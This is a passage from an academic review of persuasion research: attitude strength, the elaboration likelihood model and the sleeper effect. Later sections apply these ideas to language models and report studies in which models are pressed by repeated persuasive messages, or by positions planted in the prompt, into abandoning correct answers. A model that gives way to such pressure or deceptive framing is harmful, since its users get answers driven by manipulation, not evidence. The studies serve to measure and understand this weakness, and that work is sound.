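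This is the closest human evidence on induced attitudes, but .52 is an average of correlations among people within the same condition, not the effect of inducing an attitude. In many conditions everyone got the same information, so the correlation means that those who liked the puzzle most afterward also tended to play with it most. Someone who enjoys puzzles anyway would do both, whatever the experimenter told them. Glasman and Albarracín also left out control conditions, because people in them had no basis for forming a new attitude. The average is high partly because the attitude and behavior measures matched well. Kraus found almost the same figure for well-matched measures alone.

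The more useful results are about what made the correlation higher or lower. The table gives two estimates for each feature. The first, β, is how many standard deviations the attitude-behavior correlation rises when the feature rises by one standard deviation, with other features or details of the study design held fixed. The second is a correlation based only on comparisons between conditions in the same research report, which removes differences between laboratories, such as how they timed responses.

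| Feature of the new attitude | β across all conditions | Correlation within reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stable between two measurements | .68 | .66 |
| Comes to mind quickly | .20 (not significant) | .40 |
| Held with confidence | .21 (not significant) | .44 |
| Based on direct experience | .22 | .83 |
| Reported more than once | .12 (not significant) | .24 |
| Based on one-sided information | .23 | .12 |
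| Tied to beliefs about what the behavior would lead to | .43 | .50 |

Direct experience shows why both estimates are needed. Experiments that compared direct with indirect experience found that attitudes predicted behavior better after direct experience. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, the correlation was .54 for people who had played with puzzles and .20 for people who had learned about them indirectly, with 14 people in each group. A plain comparison across studies pointed the other way, with an average correlation of .41 with direct experience and .52 without it. But many of the studies that let people try the object used puzzles, which matter little to most people and leave a mixed impression.

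Glasman and Albarracín think that these features work by two routes, one of which is accessibility. Trying an object, or stating an opinion of it several times, makes the opinion come to mind faster when the person has to choose. Within reports, repeatedly stating an opinion correlated with accessibility at .77. Statistical tests of the whole sequence, from experience or repetition through accessibility to behavior, supported this route, but each analysis had only three data points.

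The other route is stability. Instead of retrieving an old opinion, people may form a new one from whatever information is at hand, and the two will match only if the information supports the same conclusion both times. One-sided information helps because any part of it that a person remembers supports the same conclusion. Information about the behavior itself helps because it is still relevant when the person acts. Confidence helps because it gives people less reason to reconsider.

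Glasman and Albarracín tested this route with Sobel tests, which measure whether an indirect effect, like the product *a* × *b* in the petition example, differs from zero. Scores above 1.96 are significant. The scores were 4.08 for confidence, 2.79 for one-sided information and 2.32 for behavior-relevant information. One-sided information also worked partly by raising confidence (2.03). Repeated reporting also affected behavior through stability (3.81), so the routes overlap, though accessibility and stability were almost unrelated (.06).

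A simple model shows why stability should matter. Suppose that only the attitude a person holds at the moment of acting affects the act. The correlation between the original attitude and the act is then the product of two correlations, the one between the original and current attitudes and the one between the current attitude and the act. If the current attitude correlates with the act at .60, the original attitude will correlate with the act at .54 when the two attitudes correlate at .90, and at .30 when they correlate at .50.

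But the meta-analysis measured stability as the change in a group's average attitude. If half a group becomes one point more favorable to the exams and the other half one point less, the average stays the same and the group counts as perfectly stable, although everyone has changed. The measure was also available for only 19 of the 128 conditions. The large coefficients for stability are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The evidence is better for confidence and direct experience, where the within-report results are clear.

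In the privacy case, the findings suggest that if a colleague gave the woman only arguments for the hands-off view, her resulting attitude would predict her behavior better than one formed in a balanced discussion. But this applies to matched behavior, because every study in the meta-analysis gave people a chance to do something concerning the object they had just rated, usually on the same day.

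### Is strength an explanation or a label?

If we define an attitude's strength by its consequences, we can't also use strength to explain them. If a psychologist says that the woman's opinion survived an argument with her brother because it was strong, but his only evidence of its strength is that it survived, he has only redescribed what happened. For the same reason, researchers who find no change in later behavior after a persuasion experiment can't explain the result by calling the induced attitude weak, unless they have some other evidence of weakness.

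The usual reply is that researchers can measure attributes such as certainty before the test and see whether they predict the result. They do, at least on average. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, found relatively large differences in how well attitudes predicted behavior depending on their certainty, stability, accessibility, internal consistency and basis in direct experience.

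This reply should probably leave out stability, because lasting is one of the four consequences that define strength. A finding that stable attitudes predict behavior therefore links one part of the definition to another. The other attributes avoid this problem, and experimenters have manipulated some of them directly, for example by deciding who got to play with the puzzles. The reply therefore works, but only for each attribute separately. If certainty and direct experience each help to predict behavior, it is not clear what the concept of strength adds.

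Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, conclude that "attitude strength" is only a general description, an umbrella term for several separate processes that happen to have similar results. This matters because many researchers had averaged measures of importance, certainty and knowledge into a single strength score.

Researchers who averaged the measures could cite factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated measures. In data on attitudes to capital punishment and abortion, importance and knowledge appeared to reflect the same underlying quantity. A stricter analysis of the same correlations indicated that they were separate. On a measure of misfit where .06 or less is acceptable, a model that treated importance and knowledge as one quantity scored .37 for capital punishment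 and .39 for abortion, while a model that kept them separate scored .03 and .06.

Eaton and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether two attributes have the same causes and effects, since more factor analysis will not settle the matter. In the research they review, importance and knowledge differed in both. People attached importance to a policy when it affected their own interests, mattered to people close to them or touched their core values, whereas their knowledge depended on how much they followed the news. When they then read conflicting evidence, those who cared more about the policy moderated their views less, and those who knew more moderated them slightly more, though the second result was only marginally significant. Averaging the two attributes could therefore have shown no effect.

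An experiment by Berger (1992) also separated certainty from accessibility. Repeating information about a product made people more certain of their opinions but no quicker to state them, while having people state their opinions repeatedly made them quicker but no more certain. Only certainty affected how well the opinions predicted behavior. This is some evidence against the accessibility route in the meta-analysis, which includes the same experiment, but with just 16 people per group it can't rule that route out. In an earlier experiment by Fazio and colleagues (1982), opinions correlated with behavior at .48 when people had stated them repeatedly and .30 when they hadn't, but with about 40 people per group that difference could also be chance.

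### Certain, but never acted on

Suppose the woman says she is completely certain that people should look after their own privacy, but she has never acted on that view, even by changing a setting on her phone or turning down a petition. If strength is a single quantity, it is hard to say whether her attitude is strong or weak. Most subjects in persuasion experiments resemble her, because people have rarely acted on an attitude they acquired an hour ago.

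Fazio and Zanna (1978) separated people who had direct experience with the object of their attitude from people who didn't, and confident people from doubtful ones. Glasman and Albarracín list the correlation between attitude and behavior as .68 for people with both experience and confidence, .51 for confident people without experience, .49 for doubtful people with experience, and .37 for people with neither. On these figures, the woman's certainty would make up for her lack of experience about as well as experience makes up for doubt. However, only ten people were confident and inexperienced, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −.18 to .86.

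Eaton and colleagues review a study of voters with less encouraging results. People who were certain of their views on a policy were more likely to say they would vote, but no more likely to vote. People who considered the policy important were more likely to do both. Those who were certain were, however, less willing to accept any candidate other than their own. People vote for many reasons, so turnout is a poor match for an attitude toward one policy, but this was equally true for importance, which still predicted turnout.

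The umbrella view fits this case better than a single scale does. It implies that the woman may be hard to argue with, dismiss alternatives quickly and sincerely say that she will act, but that her certainty is a poor predictor of whether she will. An experimenter who asked only how certain she was would learn mainly about her resistance to persuasion.

### Strength in a language model

Several of these attributes have counterparts in a language model, and Bassili's division applies to them too. A researcher can ask a model to rate its confidence, which is a self-report. With many models, the researcher can also read the probability the model gives each possible answer. This is closer to a performance measure, because the probability is part of the computation that produces the answer. It also helps with the control problem in Geng and colleagues' experiments, because it shows how often an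 answer would change by chance.

Researchers can also measure the strength of a model's attitude by how extreme its answer is on a rating scale, how consistent the answer stays when they reword the question, and how well it resists a counterargument. Response speed is a poor measure for models, because it depends mostly on the hardware and on how much text the model writes.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested how well models resist repeated persuasion and how this relates to their stated confidence. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research, and whether a piece of text was hateful. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and read the model's answer from its probabilities.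 They kept this check out of the conversation so that it could not influence the next reply.

Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one within four messages. The averages were 71.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 49.3 and 32.5 for the smaller and larger Qwen models, 21.7 for the larger Llama model, 19.7 for Mistral 7B, and 3.5 for the smaller Llama model. When the smaller Llama model changed its answer, it did so after the first message 82.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, a model from the same family, answered with at least 95 percent confidence.

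Huang and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. In people, stating an attitude repeatedly tends to strengthen it, but the models' average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. For the smaller Qwen model on hateful text, it dropped from 61.1 to 4.9. Mistral 7B, however, gained 36.3 points on factual questions.

This result concerns the effect of asking for a rating, not whether the rating is informative. Huang and colleagues call stated confidence a surface signal that is only weakly connected to what the model goes on to answer. But in their data, answers that began with lower confidence were more likely to change, and confidence fell step by step before a change. The ratings therefore carried some information about resistance, much as certainty does in people.

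A model can also resist persuasion because of its instructions rather than the strength of its stance. GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1 to 95.0 when the researchers told it to keep its correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments. (The starting figure is lower than 71.7 because this comparison also covered other styles of persuasion.) The instruction added no knowledge or reasons about any particular question. Similarly, a person whose employer has told him not to give way may look equally firm without holding his opinions strongly. An experiment that treats a model's resistance as a sign of a strong attitude therefore needs to keep such instructions constant.

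The questions in that study mostly have correct answers, so they test beliefs about facts more than evaluations. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, July 2026) used 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The researchers tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Phi-4, Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. Each model answered on a 7-point scale, and the researchers recorded the probability of each point. They couldn't get these probabilities from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they estimated them from 20 answers per question.

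The models differed in certainty before anyone argued with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its preferred answer an average probability of .98, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about .69. The researchers also reworded about 16 of the dilemmas twice. The preferred answer stayed the same in all three versions in only 50 to 75 percent of cases, though models that leaned strongly one way on a dilemma mostly kept leaning that way.

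The models moved proportionally further toward an opposing argument when its position was closer to their own. They closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap when the argument recommended a position one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 percent when it was four or more points away. This pattern did not hold on a set of 17 factual questions. Group pressure also mattered. When three copies of the same model all argued against a model's position, the five more capable models ended up less than 50 percent confident in it in 41.5 percent of trials, compared with 91.5 percent for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5.

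Wang and Koch also tested directly whether certainty predicts resistance. They estimated how a model's starting probability, the counterpart of certainty, affected its movement toward the argument's position, with distance and extremity held fixed. In DeepSeek-V3.2, higher probability went with less movement (a coefficient of −0.17). The coefficients for GPT-4o and Phi-4 were also negative, at about −0.10 each, but their confidence intervals included zero. Qwen-2.5 showed no sign of the effect. Starting probability was therefore a weak predictor of resistance in these four models.

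Another of Wang and Koch's tests may be weaker evidence of durable new attitudes than it looks. They attributed to each model a position it had not preferred, for example by telling it that this had been its previous answer, and many models accepted it. They then argued for the model's original position. Seven of the models kept between 26 and 47 percent of the planted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86 percent. Wang and Koch interpret this as the models defending positions because they had committed to them. But they describe the second step as an independent call that restated the planted position next to the counterargument. If so, the model had no record of having accepted the position and could only weigh the restatement against the counterargument. The survival rates would then measure how much the restatement influenced the model, and would be weak evidence that it had come to hold the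 view.

Wang and Koch acknowledge that their more capable models are mostly also their newer ones, so it is hard to say what made them more resistant. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues gave the models a task after the persuasion. Their results link stated confidence and answer probability to resistance, one of the four consequences that define strength, but do not show whether either measure would predict what a model does later.

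## Central and peripheral processing

Certainty and accessibility describe an attitude that a person already has. The elaboration likelihood model covers the earlier stage when a person receives a message. It links the strength of the resulting attitude to elaboration, the amount of thought the person gives to the message's arguments. "Likelihood" is the chance that someone will think hard about those arguments in a given situation. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the model from the late 1970s, originally to explain why some changes of attitude last and others fade.

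### How the theory works

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message they meet. Suppose the woman's colleague gives her five arguments for leaving privacy to individuals. What happens next depends on several questions:

1. Does she want to think about the arguments? She is more likely to if the subject affects her personally, if she is responsible for a decision, or if she enjoys thinking in general, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition.
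2. Is she able to? A noisy office, a confusing explanation or too little knowledge of the subject could each prevent it.
3. If she is willing and able, what does she think? Mostly favorable thoughts move her toward her colleague's position, and mostly unfavorable ones move her away from it, provided that the new thoughts stay in her memory.
4. If she is unwilling or unable, is there a cue? She may agree because her colleague is a lawyer, because she likes him, or because five reasons sound like a lot. Without a cue, she keeps her original view.

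In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people change their attitudes through the central route when they weigh the arguments, and through the peripheral route when they rely on a cue. The two routes are ends of a continuum, so a person can think a little about the arguments and also rely on a cue.

The same piece of information can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. In an early study of shampoo advertisements, Petty and Cacioppo expected attractive endorsers to sway mainly people who had no stake in the product, but the endorsers swayed everyone equally. They reasoned that the endorsers' hair was itself evidence that the shampoo worked.

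### Crossing strong and weak arguments with involvement

Researchers can't observe how much someone thinks, so they infer it from what changes the person's mind. A simplified formula shows the logic. Suppose that a person's attitude after a message is

attitude = e × A + (1 − e) × C

Here e is how much the person thinks about the arguments, from 0 to 1, A is the attitude the arguments alone would produce, and C is the attitude the cue alone would produce. Let A be 1 for strong arguments and −1 for weak ones, since weak arguments tend to provoke objections. Let C be 1 for an expert source and −1 for a non-expert.

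The difference in attitude between people who hear strong arguments and people who hear weak ones is then 2e, and the difference between people who hear an expert and people who hear a non-expert is 2(1 − e). These gaps are 1.6 and 0.4 for someone who thinks a lot (e = 0.8), and 0.4 and 1.6 for someone who barely thinks (e = 0.2). A large gap between strong and weak arguments is therefore a sign that people thought about the arguments.

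Experimenters usually vary how much people think about a message by varying involvement, which is how much the issue matters to them. Involvement makes people agree more with strong arguments and less with weak ones, so experimenters need to test both. A researcher who tested only strong arguments might conclude that involvement makes people easier to persuade, and one who tested only weak arguments might conclude the opposite.

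### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, used this design with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording that called for a comprehensive exam, which students would have to pass in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

- Half the students learned that the university might adopt the exam next year, and half that any change would come in ten years, long after they had left.
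- The recording supposedly came from either a high school class or a national commission on higher education with a Princeton professor in the chair.
- It gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. A strong argument was that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. A weak one was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

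In earlier tests, the strong arguments had prompted mostly favorable thoughts and the weak ones mostly objections. The table shows the average attitude toward the exam, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Exam would start | Strong, expert | Strong, non-expert | Weak, expert | Weak, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | .64 | .61 | −.38 | −.58 |
| In ten years | .40 | −.12 | .25 | −.64 |

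Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the expert was more persuasive than the non-expert by only 0.1. Among the other students, the difference was 0.3 for arguments and 0.7 for sources. Averaged over all the messages, the two groups of students had almost the same attitude (.07 and −.03), so without the crossed design, personal relevance would have seemed to make no difference.

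The evidence is weaker for the peripheral route than for the central one. The change in the source gap only just reached statistical significance. About two years later, the researchers surveyed another 18 students without playing them a recording, and these students averaged −.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about next year's exam differed reliably from them. So the experiment shows that good arguments persuaded involved students, but it doesn't firmly establish that an expert's name persuaded uninvolved ones.

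The number of arguments students could recall was also nearly unrelated to how much they agreed, with correlations of .05 for strong arguments and −.09 for weak ones. Testing whether the woman remembers what her colleague said would therefore be a poor way to find out whether she thought it through.

### The razor experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) applied the design to advertising in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* and added a question about buying. They gave 160 students a booklet of 12 advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Students in the high-involvement group expected to choose a razor as a gift and learned that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. Those in the low-involvement group expected to choose toothpaste and learned that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

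The strong advertisement claimed, among other things, that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak one pointed out that Edge floated and came in various colors. The endorsers were either a well-known golfer and a well-known tennis player or ordinary middle-aged people from Bakersfield, California.

Strong arguments raised the highly involved students' opinion of the razor by about 3.1 points on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.9 points for the less involved students. The famous athletes raised the less involved students' opinion by about 1.1 points and made no reliable difference to the highly involved students' opinion.

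The students also rated how likely they would be to buy Edge the next time they needed a razor. Their opinion of the product correlated with this rating at .59 under high involvement and .36 under low involvement, though the difference between the correlations was not quite significant (p < .07). Strong arguments raised the purchase ratings, but the endorsers didn't. Petty and colleagues take these results as some support for the claim that centrally formed attitudes predict behavior better.

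But the study measured students' intention to buy the razor, not actual purchases, and intentions change more readily than acts do. The correlation might also be lower in the less involved group for a simpler reason. Its members believed that Edge would not be on sale near them, so a student who liked the razor could sensibly say that she was unlikely to buy it. Her answer would weaken the correlation regardless of how she had formed her opinion.

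### Do centrally formed attitudes last, resist attack and guide behavior?

The theory addresses carry-over in its seventh and last postulate, which is that attitude changes from weighing arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better than changes that come mostly from cues. These consequences define attitude strength, so the postulate amounts to a claim that thinking produces strong attitudes. The experiments with exams and razors measured attitudes immediately, so they tested when people use arguments and when they use cues, but not this postulate.

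*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) did test persistence. Chaiken worked from a similar theory, in which people either analyze a message systematically or apply a rule of thumb such as "I agree with people I like." In the study, 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours. Some expected to discuss that proposal at a second session, and others a different topic. About ten days later, a caller who claimed to be running a campus survey asked for their opinions again. The table shows how far opinions had moved on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

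| Expected to discuss the proposal | Administrator | Right away | About ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| Yes | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| No | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| No | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The likable administrator was about equally persuasive at first whether or not students expected to discuss his proposal. Ten days later, his influence had dropped by more than a third among students who did not expect a discussion but had persisted among those who did. The postulate predicts this pattern.

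But its interpretation depends on the students having used different routes at the start, and the evidence for that is weak. The effects of likability and of the number of arguments did not differ significantly between the two levels of involvement (p = .25 and .24). Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman also object that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so being persuaded more by six arguments than by two may itself be a response to a cue.

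The ten days before the call are also a problem. Chaiken had told the students that she would schedule the second session later in the semester, and she didn't reveal the truth until after the call, so those who expected to discuss the proposal still had a reason to think about it. Their opinions may have lasted because they kept thinking about the proposal, not because of how they had formed those opinions.

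Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall relevant information evaluated an opposing message critically and changed little. Those with less information relied on external cues and changed more. This supports the claim that ability affects how people process a message, but the resistant people already had their knowledge, so it doesn't show that an attitude newly formed through argument will resist attack. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) tested this more directly. They found that newly changed attitudes faded less and stood up better to an opposing message in people with a high need for cognition. The researchers did not assign that trait, so those people may have differed in other ways, such as in general knowledge.

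The evidence on behavior has a similar weakness. In a survey on the 1984 presidential election, Cacioppo, Petty and two colleagues found that attitudes to the candidates predicted votes better among people with a high need for cognition. This goes beyond intentions, although the votes were self-reported. But people already held these attitudes, and those who enjoy thinking may also know more about politics. Voting for a candidate is also matched behavior, so the result doesn't show whether a centrally formed attitude is more likely to affect an unrelated task.

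Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments neither confirm nor refute the postulate, because they didn't measure how much thinking people did. Factual arguments had a weak effect on signatures, but the postulate concerns how well an attitude predicts behavior once it has changed. An appeal that gets existing supporters to sign could produce more action than arguments do, even if the postulate is true.

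### Objections

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, argue that researchers had used "involvement" to mean three different things. An issue can bear on a person's values, as abortion often does. It can affect outcomes she wants, as the exam did for students who hoped to graduate. Or it can affect the impression she makes on others, as when she expects to discuss it in public.

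Their meta-analysis found that people were harder to persuade when their values were at stake. When outcomes were at stake, involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, weak ones less persuasive. When people expected others to judge their opinions, involvement made them slightly harder to persuade. Only the result for outcomes fits the simple account in which involvement makes people think more, which makes good arguments more persuasive.

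Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for biased thinking. Someone with strong values may think hard about a message mainly to find fault with it, and so change little despite a lot of elaboration. Petty and Cacioppo had also conceded that the usual effects might not appear when an issue is closely tied to central values. Johnson and Eagly reply that a link to values is a different kind of involvement, not an extreme degree of the same kind. One test would be whether people whose values are at stake are still persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones. If they are, they are probably weighing the arguments, even if they rarely change their minds.

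The distinction especially weakens the evidence for persistence. Johnson and Eagly class Chaiken's first experiment with those in which people worry about the impression they make, because her involved students expected to discuss the proposal. In the experiments with exams and razors, involved people had a stake in the outcome. The best evidence that involved people use arguments therefore comes from a different kind of involvement than the evidence that their opinions last. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls even the results for outcome involvement "somewhat unstable" and argues that involvement produces even-handed thinking only when people know little about the subject.

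In 1999 Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson questioned whether there are two routes. They argued that a source's expertise is a kind of evidence. "Experts are usually right, and she is an expert" is a short argument, which a person can examine closely or barely notice. They pointed out that in the standard experiments the information about the source was brief and simple, while the arguments were long and demanding. This was true of the exam experiment, where a student could take in "a class at a local high school" immediately but had to listen to eight arguments. When Kruglanski and Thompson gave readers a long description of the source, its expertise affected involved readers more than uninvolved ones, the reverse of the usual result.

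A detail in the exam experiment supports them. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, while those who heard the weak arguments rated them at 4.9. Information about who the author was made a smaller difference, 6.8 against 5.7. The students evidently treated the arguments as evidence about the source, so the two were not separate influences.

Petty and two colleagues replied that their theory never equated cues with sources or arguments with messages, and the shampoo study supports them. But if an endorser's face can be either a cue or an argument, a researcher can always decide which it was after seeing the results. The theory makes a testable prediction only when something other than the result, such as a pretest, establishes which role the information plays.

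The disagreement may matter less for carry-over than it seems. If there is only one process, the seventh postulate can be restated as a claim about the amount of thought. A credential that someone has examined carefully should then leave as strong an attitude as an argument she has examined just as carefully. That claim would still be worth testing, and researchers would not need to sort messages into cues and arguments.

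A more practical challenge came from Many Labs 3, a replication project published in 2016. Laboratories at about 20 universities repeated a 1983 experiment in which strong arguments had a greater advantage over weak ones among people with a high need for cognition. They did not find that difference. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu replied in 2017 that the project had shortened the messages and the need-for-cognition questionnaire, among other changes. They then tested the Many Labs 3 procedure alongside their own, and found the original result only with their own.

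This reply is much better because it tests its explanation instead of only listing the differences. The result also means that the effect depends on getting the details right, and it is a reason for caution about the exam experiment, which had only about 18 students in each group. But the dispute is about whether motivation increases the use of arguments, and Many Labs 3 did not test whether thinking makes attitudes last or affects what people do.

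### What could stand in for motivation and ability in a language model

An experimenter could try to vary how much a language model uses the arguments in a message by changing its reasoning budget, the competing load or the stated stakes. These are possible stand-ins for boredom, tiredness and an upcoming exam, which don't apply to a model.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often let users limit its length. Longer reasoning does not necessarily mean more elaboration, which Petty and Cacioppo distinguish from effort. In their example, a text with distracting labels printed among its sentences takes more effort to read, yet the reader may evaluate its arguments less. A model could likewise write at length about the speaker's credentials, or about how to answer without offending the user.

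To imitate distraction, an experimenter could give the model a second task alongside the message or scatter the arguments through irrelevant text. This may make its answers worse, as distraction does for people, though probably for different reasons. The closest match to the exam experiment is to tell the model that its recommendation will take effect either next week or in ten years. The model has nothing to gain or lose, so this statement may simply work as an instruction to be careful.

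The crossed design is useful here because it works even if the model doesn't care about anything. If a larger reasoning budget widens the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments and narrows the gap between expert and non-expert sources, the model is relying more on the arguments. The experimenter would need to check beforehand that the model, and not just human readers, rates the strong arguments as strong.

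The link between thinking about a message and lasting attitude change is harder to apply to language models. In people, elaboration is supposed to make an attitude last by tying new thoughts to what they already know. In a model, the message stays in the context window word for word whether or not the model reasoned about it. Some systems remove the model's earlier reasoning from the window, so after a few exchanges, a model that reasoned at length might have the same text in its context as one that answered at once.

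### Arguments and cues in experiments on models

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tested 11 persuasion strategies from psychology on four models, including GPT-4o. The persuader tried to make the listener accept a false fact, such as that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris instead of Munich. The strategies included good arguments, many arguments, appeals to authority and repetition. No strategy worked best in every case. In the Roth example, an appeal to authority persuaded GPT-4o while a long list of arguments failed. The list did better in another example, about the language of an artists' society.

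This shows that both source claims and arguments can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show when each does. Ju and colleagues tested the strategies one at a time, so their study doesn't show whether an authority matters less when the arguments are good. They also didn't vary how much the listener reasoned. The strategies overlap, because the message from the supposed scholar of European culture also cited a journal study, which is a kind of argument.

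The researchers scored the answer immediately after the message. When the persuaders chose their own approach, persuasion succeeded noticeably less often once the researchers reworded the question. Answers to questions about neighboring facts mostly stayed correct. The shifts were therefore often too narrow to carry over to a reworded question, though the researchers did not compare shifts caused by arguments with those caused by cues.

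Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, had models judge 15 cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker models wrote arguments for both sides, and other models decided the cases. The researchers examined how much a decision depended on the quality of the advocate, and separated an argument's legal content from its rhetorical form. This separation is closer to the distinction between arguments and cues, although eloquence is a feature of the message, not its source.

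They chose three countries partly because models probably know more American law than Irish law, and they reasoned that a model might be harder to persuade where it has knowledge to rely on. Wood and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. They measured the model's decision on each case, so the design does not test whether a shift lasts or affects another task.

Suttle and Lillis also cite earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that more thinking will make people harder to persuade with weak arguments and easier to persuade with strong ones, so more elaboration alone would not explain a general drop in persuasion. The drop could mean that the arguments were poor, that the models could already answer correctly, or that their training had made them less likely to change position.

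None of these experiments shows that argument-driven shifts in a model last longer or affect its behavior more than cue-driven ones. Geng and colleagues come closest to testing the claim about behavior. They found that the choice of persuasion technique affected stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on behavior. If supplying facts had worked through something like the central route, then under the seventh postulate behavior should have followed beliefs more closely. But they didn't vary how much the model reasoned or how good the facts were, so there is no way to tell which route, if either, produced its answers.

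## Decay, persistence and the sleeper effect

Persuasion usually fades, and follow-up studies show roughly how fast. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets in which researchers measured opinions at least twice after a message. The first follow-up came 18 days later on average. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much closer recipients were to the message's position than people who had received no message.

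| What people received | Right away | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Message from a credible source | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The message alone lost about two fifths of its effect by the follow-up, and the message from a credible source lost about half. If the effect faded at a constant proportional rate, the message alone would lose half its effect in about 25 days. This is a rough estimate, because two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the rate was constant.

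Fading also makes any effect on behavior harder to detect. By the earlier calculation for a matched act, an experiment on the message alone would need about 560 people per group if it measured behavior right away and about 1,500 if it did so 18 days later.

The people in the last row of the table received a discounting cue, which is information that makes people reject a message at first, such as a sign that its source is untrustworthy. The message barely persuaded them initially, but by the follow-up they were about as persuaded as everyone else. Psychologists call this delayed rise in a message's influence the sleeper effect.

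### Rising influence and slower fading

Researchers have used the name "sleeper effect" for two patterns. In the absolute sleeper effect, the message's influence on people who received the cue rises over time. In the relative sleeper effect, that influence may fall, but by less than it does among people who received the message without the cue. The table below shows invented averages for agreement on a 7-point scale.

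| Group (invented data) | Right away | Weeks later, absolute effect | Weeks later, relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Message plus cue | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| No message | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Let M, C and N be the averages of the three groups in the order of the table, and let 1 and 2 be the two times. An absolute effect requires

(C₂ − C₁) − (N₂ − N₁) > 0

and a relative effect requires only

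(C₂ − C₁) − (M₂ − M₁) > 0.

The first quantity is 0.4 in the absolute column and −0.1 in the relative column. The second is 0.8 and 0.3.

The no-message group shows whether opinions would have risen anyway, perhaps because of something in the news. It also reveals any boomerang effect, in which a message at first pushes people away from its position. If the cue group had started at 3.5 and climbed back to 4.0, the rise would show only that their initial irritation with the message had worn off.

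A relative sleeper effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it can appear even when nobody has forgotten the source. Suppose every message keeps 60 percent of its initial effect, whoever delivered it. The message-only group then drops from 1.0 points above the no-message group to 0.6, and the cue group drops from 0.2 to 0.12. The message-only group loses 0.4 points and the cue group only 0.08, because the cue group started with a smaller effect. These figures almost exactly match the relative column.

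### The early experiments

The effect first appeared in research for the US Army during the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) asked soldiers for their opinions either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. One explanation was that the audience at first distrusted the film because of its source, and later forgot who made it.

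But Gillig and Greenwald (1974) point out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that the rise appeared on only some of the opinion questions, and that the original researchers gave no rule for predicting which ones would show it. On a long questionnaire, a few answers will rise by chance.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) manipulated trust directly by attributing messages on four topics, including antihistamines and atomic submarines, to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first but lost influence over time, while the influence of the untrustworthy ones rose slightly. In Kumkale and Albarracín's reanalysis, the four rises ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, and none was reliably different from zero by itself.

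The readers could still name the untrustworthy sources at the follow-up, so Hovland and Weiss dropped the idea that people forget the source. They proposed instead that people stop connecting the source with the message.

If the connection in memory between a message and its source only weakens, a reminder of the source should restore it. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this by reminding some people of the source just before the second measurement. Among people who had heard the untrustworthy source, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it. Neither change was reliably different from zero, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.14 to 0.78. The study nevertheless became the best-known evidence that people stop connecting a message with its source.

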